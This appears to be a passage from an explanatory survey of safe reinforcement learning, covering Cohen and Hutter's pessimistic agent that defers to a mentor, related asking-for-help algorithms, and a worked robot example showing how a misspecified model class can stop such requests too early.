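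Designers can also run such checks on the assumptions of a learning method. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) checked Bayesian versions of Q-learning, which estimate the long-run value of each action. These methods usually assume that the errors in their estimates are normally distributed. Across 19 test environments, the errors often were not, and a common alternative, the logistic distribution, did not fit properly either. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the agent's confidence estimates can stay wrong even with unlimited data.

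### Asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that can hand a decision to a person when it is uncertain about its models. At each step, it ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over those models. If the models disagree about an action, the one that predicts the lowest return determines the action's value, so the agent avoids actions whose results are uncertain.

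Such pessimism discourages exploration, so a mentor provides it. The agent also keeps a belief about the mentor's policy, which it learns from the mentor's past choices. At each step, it samples a world-model and a mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates the value $X$ of following that policy in that world. If $Y$ is the value of its own pessimistic plan and $Z$ is a random positive number, the agent asks the mentor to act whenever

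$$X > Y + Z .$$

It also asks if $Y$ is zero. It therefore asks most often when the mentor might do much better than a cautious plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, the designer can choose the world-models and $\beta$ so that, with probability as close to one as desired, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. This doesn't require the designer to know which events to worry about.

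A large enough class of models makes this possible because it can contain, for each model, a copy that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and gives almost no reward afterwards. Data from before the event can't distinguish the copy from the original, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers, and the agent avoids the event because it plans for the worst case among them. A robot whose only models are "dry" and "wet" has no such copies, so it doesn't get this protection.

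Both results assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and the mentor's true policy is among its mentor models. Cohen and Hutter argue that the assumption is harmless if the class contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. But the agent can't compute with such a class, and any class small enough to compute with may omit the true environment.

If it does, the agent can stop asking for help while it is still wrong. Suppose the robot uses $\beta = 0.95$ on the floor with a slip probability of 0.3 and starts with even odds between "dry" and "wet". The mentor can see that fast steps are worthwhile there, and always goes fast. At first both models are plausible, so the robot's own plan is to step carefully for 0.5 per step. Half the time it samples "dry", where the mentor's policy would be worth 1.6, and it may then ask for help.

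Each time the mentor takes a fast step, the log odds of "wet" rise by 0.071 on average, because "wet" is the nearer of the two wrong models. The probability of "wet" reaches 0.95 after about 41 such steps and 0.999 after about 97. In the wet model, the mentor's fast steps are worth nothing, so the robot expects no benefit from asking, and every answer makes the next request less likely. The requests eventually stop, as the theorem predicts for an agent with the right models, but the robot still earns only 0.5 per step where its mentor would earn 0.8.

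The robot in that example is merely too cautious, but the same mechanism can make it reckless. Beside the machine, a mentor who knows about the repair bills steps carefully. A robot that is certain of "dry" values the mentor's policy at 0.5 per step and its own fast steps at 1.6, so it doesn't ask the mentor. Because the robot updates its world-models only from observations and rewards, the mentor's caution changes its belief about the mentor but not its belief about the floor.

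An agent can decide when to ask a mentor for help without relying on its beliefs about the world. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Both the rate of asking and the regret can fall to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense. This assumption limits how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be, and the agent doesn't need a correct model of the environment.

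*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a related rule, in which the agent asks for help whenever its current state is far from those where it has asked before. Settling on the wrong model can't stop the agent from asking. But the rule depends on the designer's measure of distance, and a hidden change may not alter the observed state. If the robot's state is just its position, it won't ask for help when oil spills on a floor it already knows. The designer could add recent slips to the state, so that a long run of them counted as unfamiliar. The rule would then also work as a test of surprise, and like the slip count, it would miss the repair bill.
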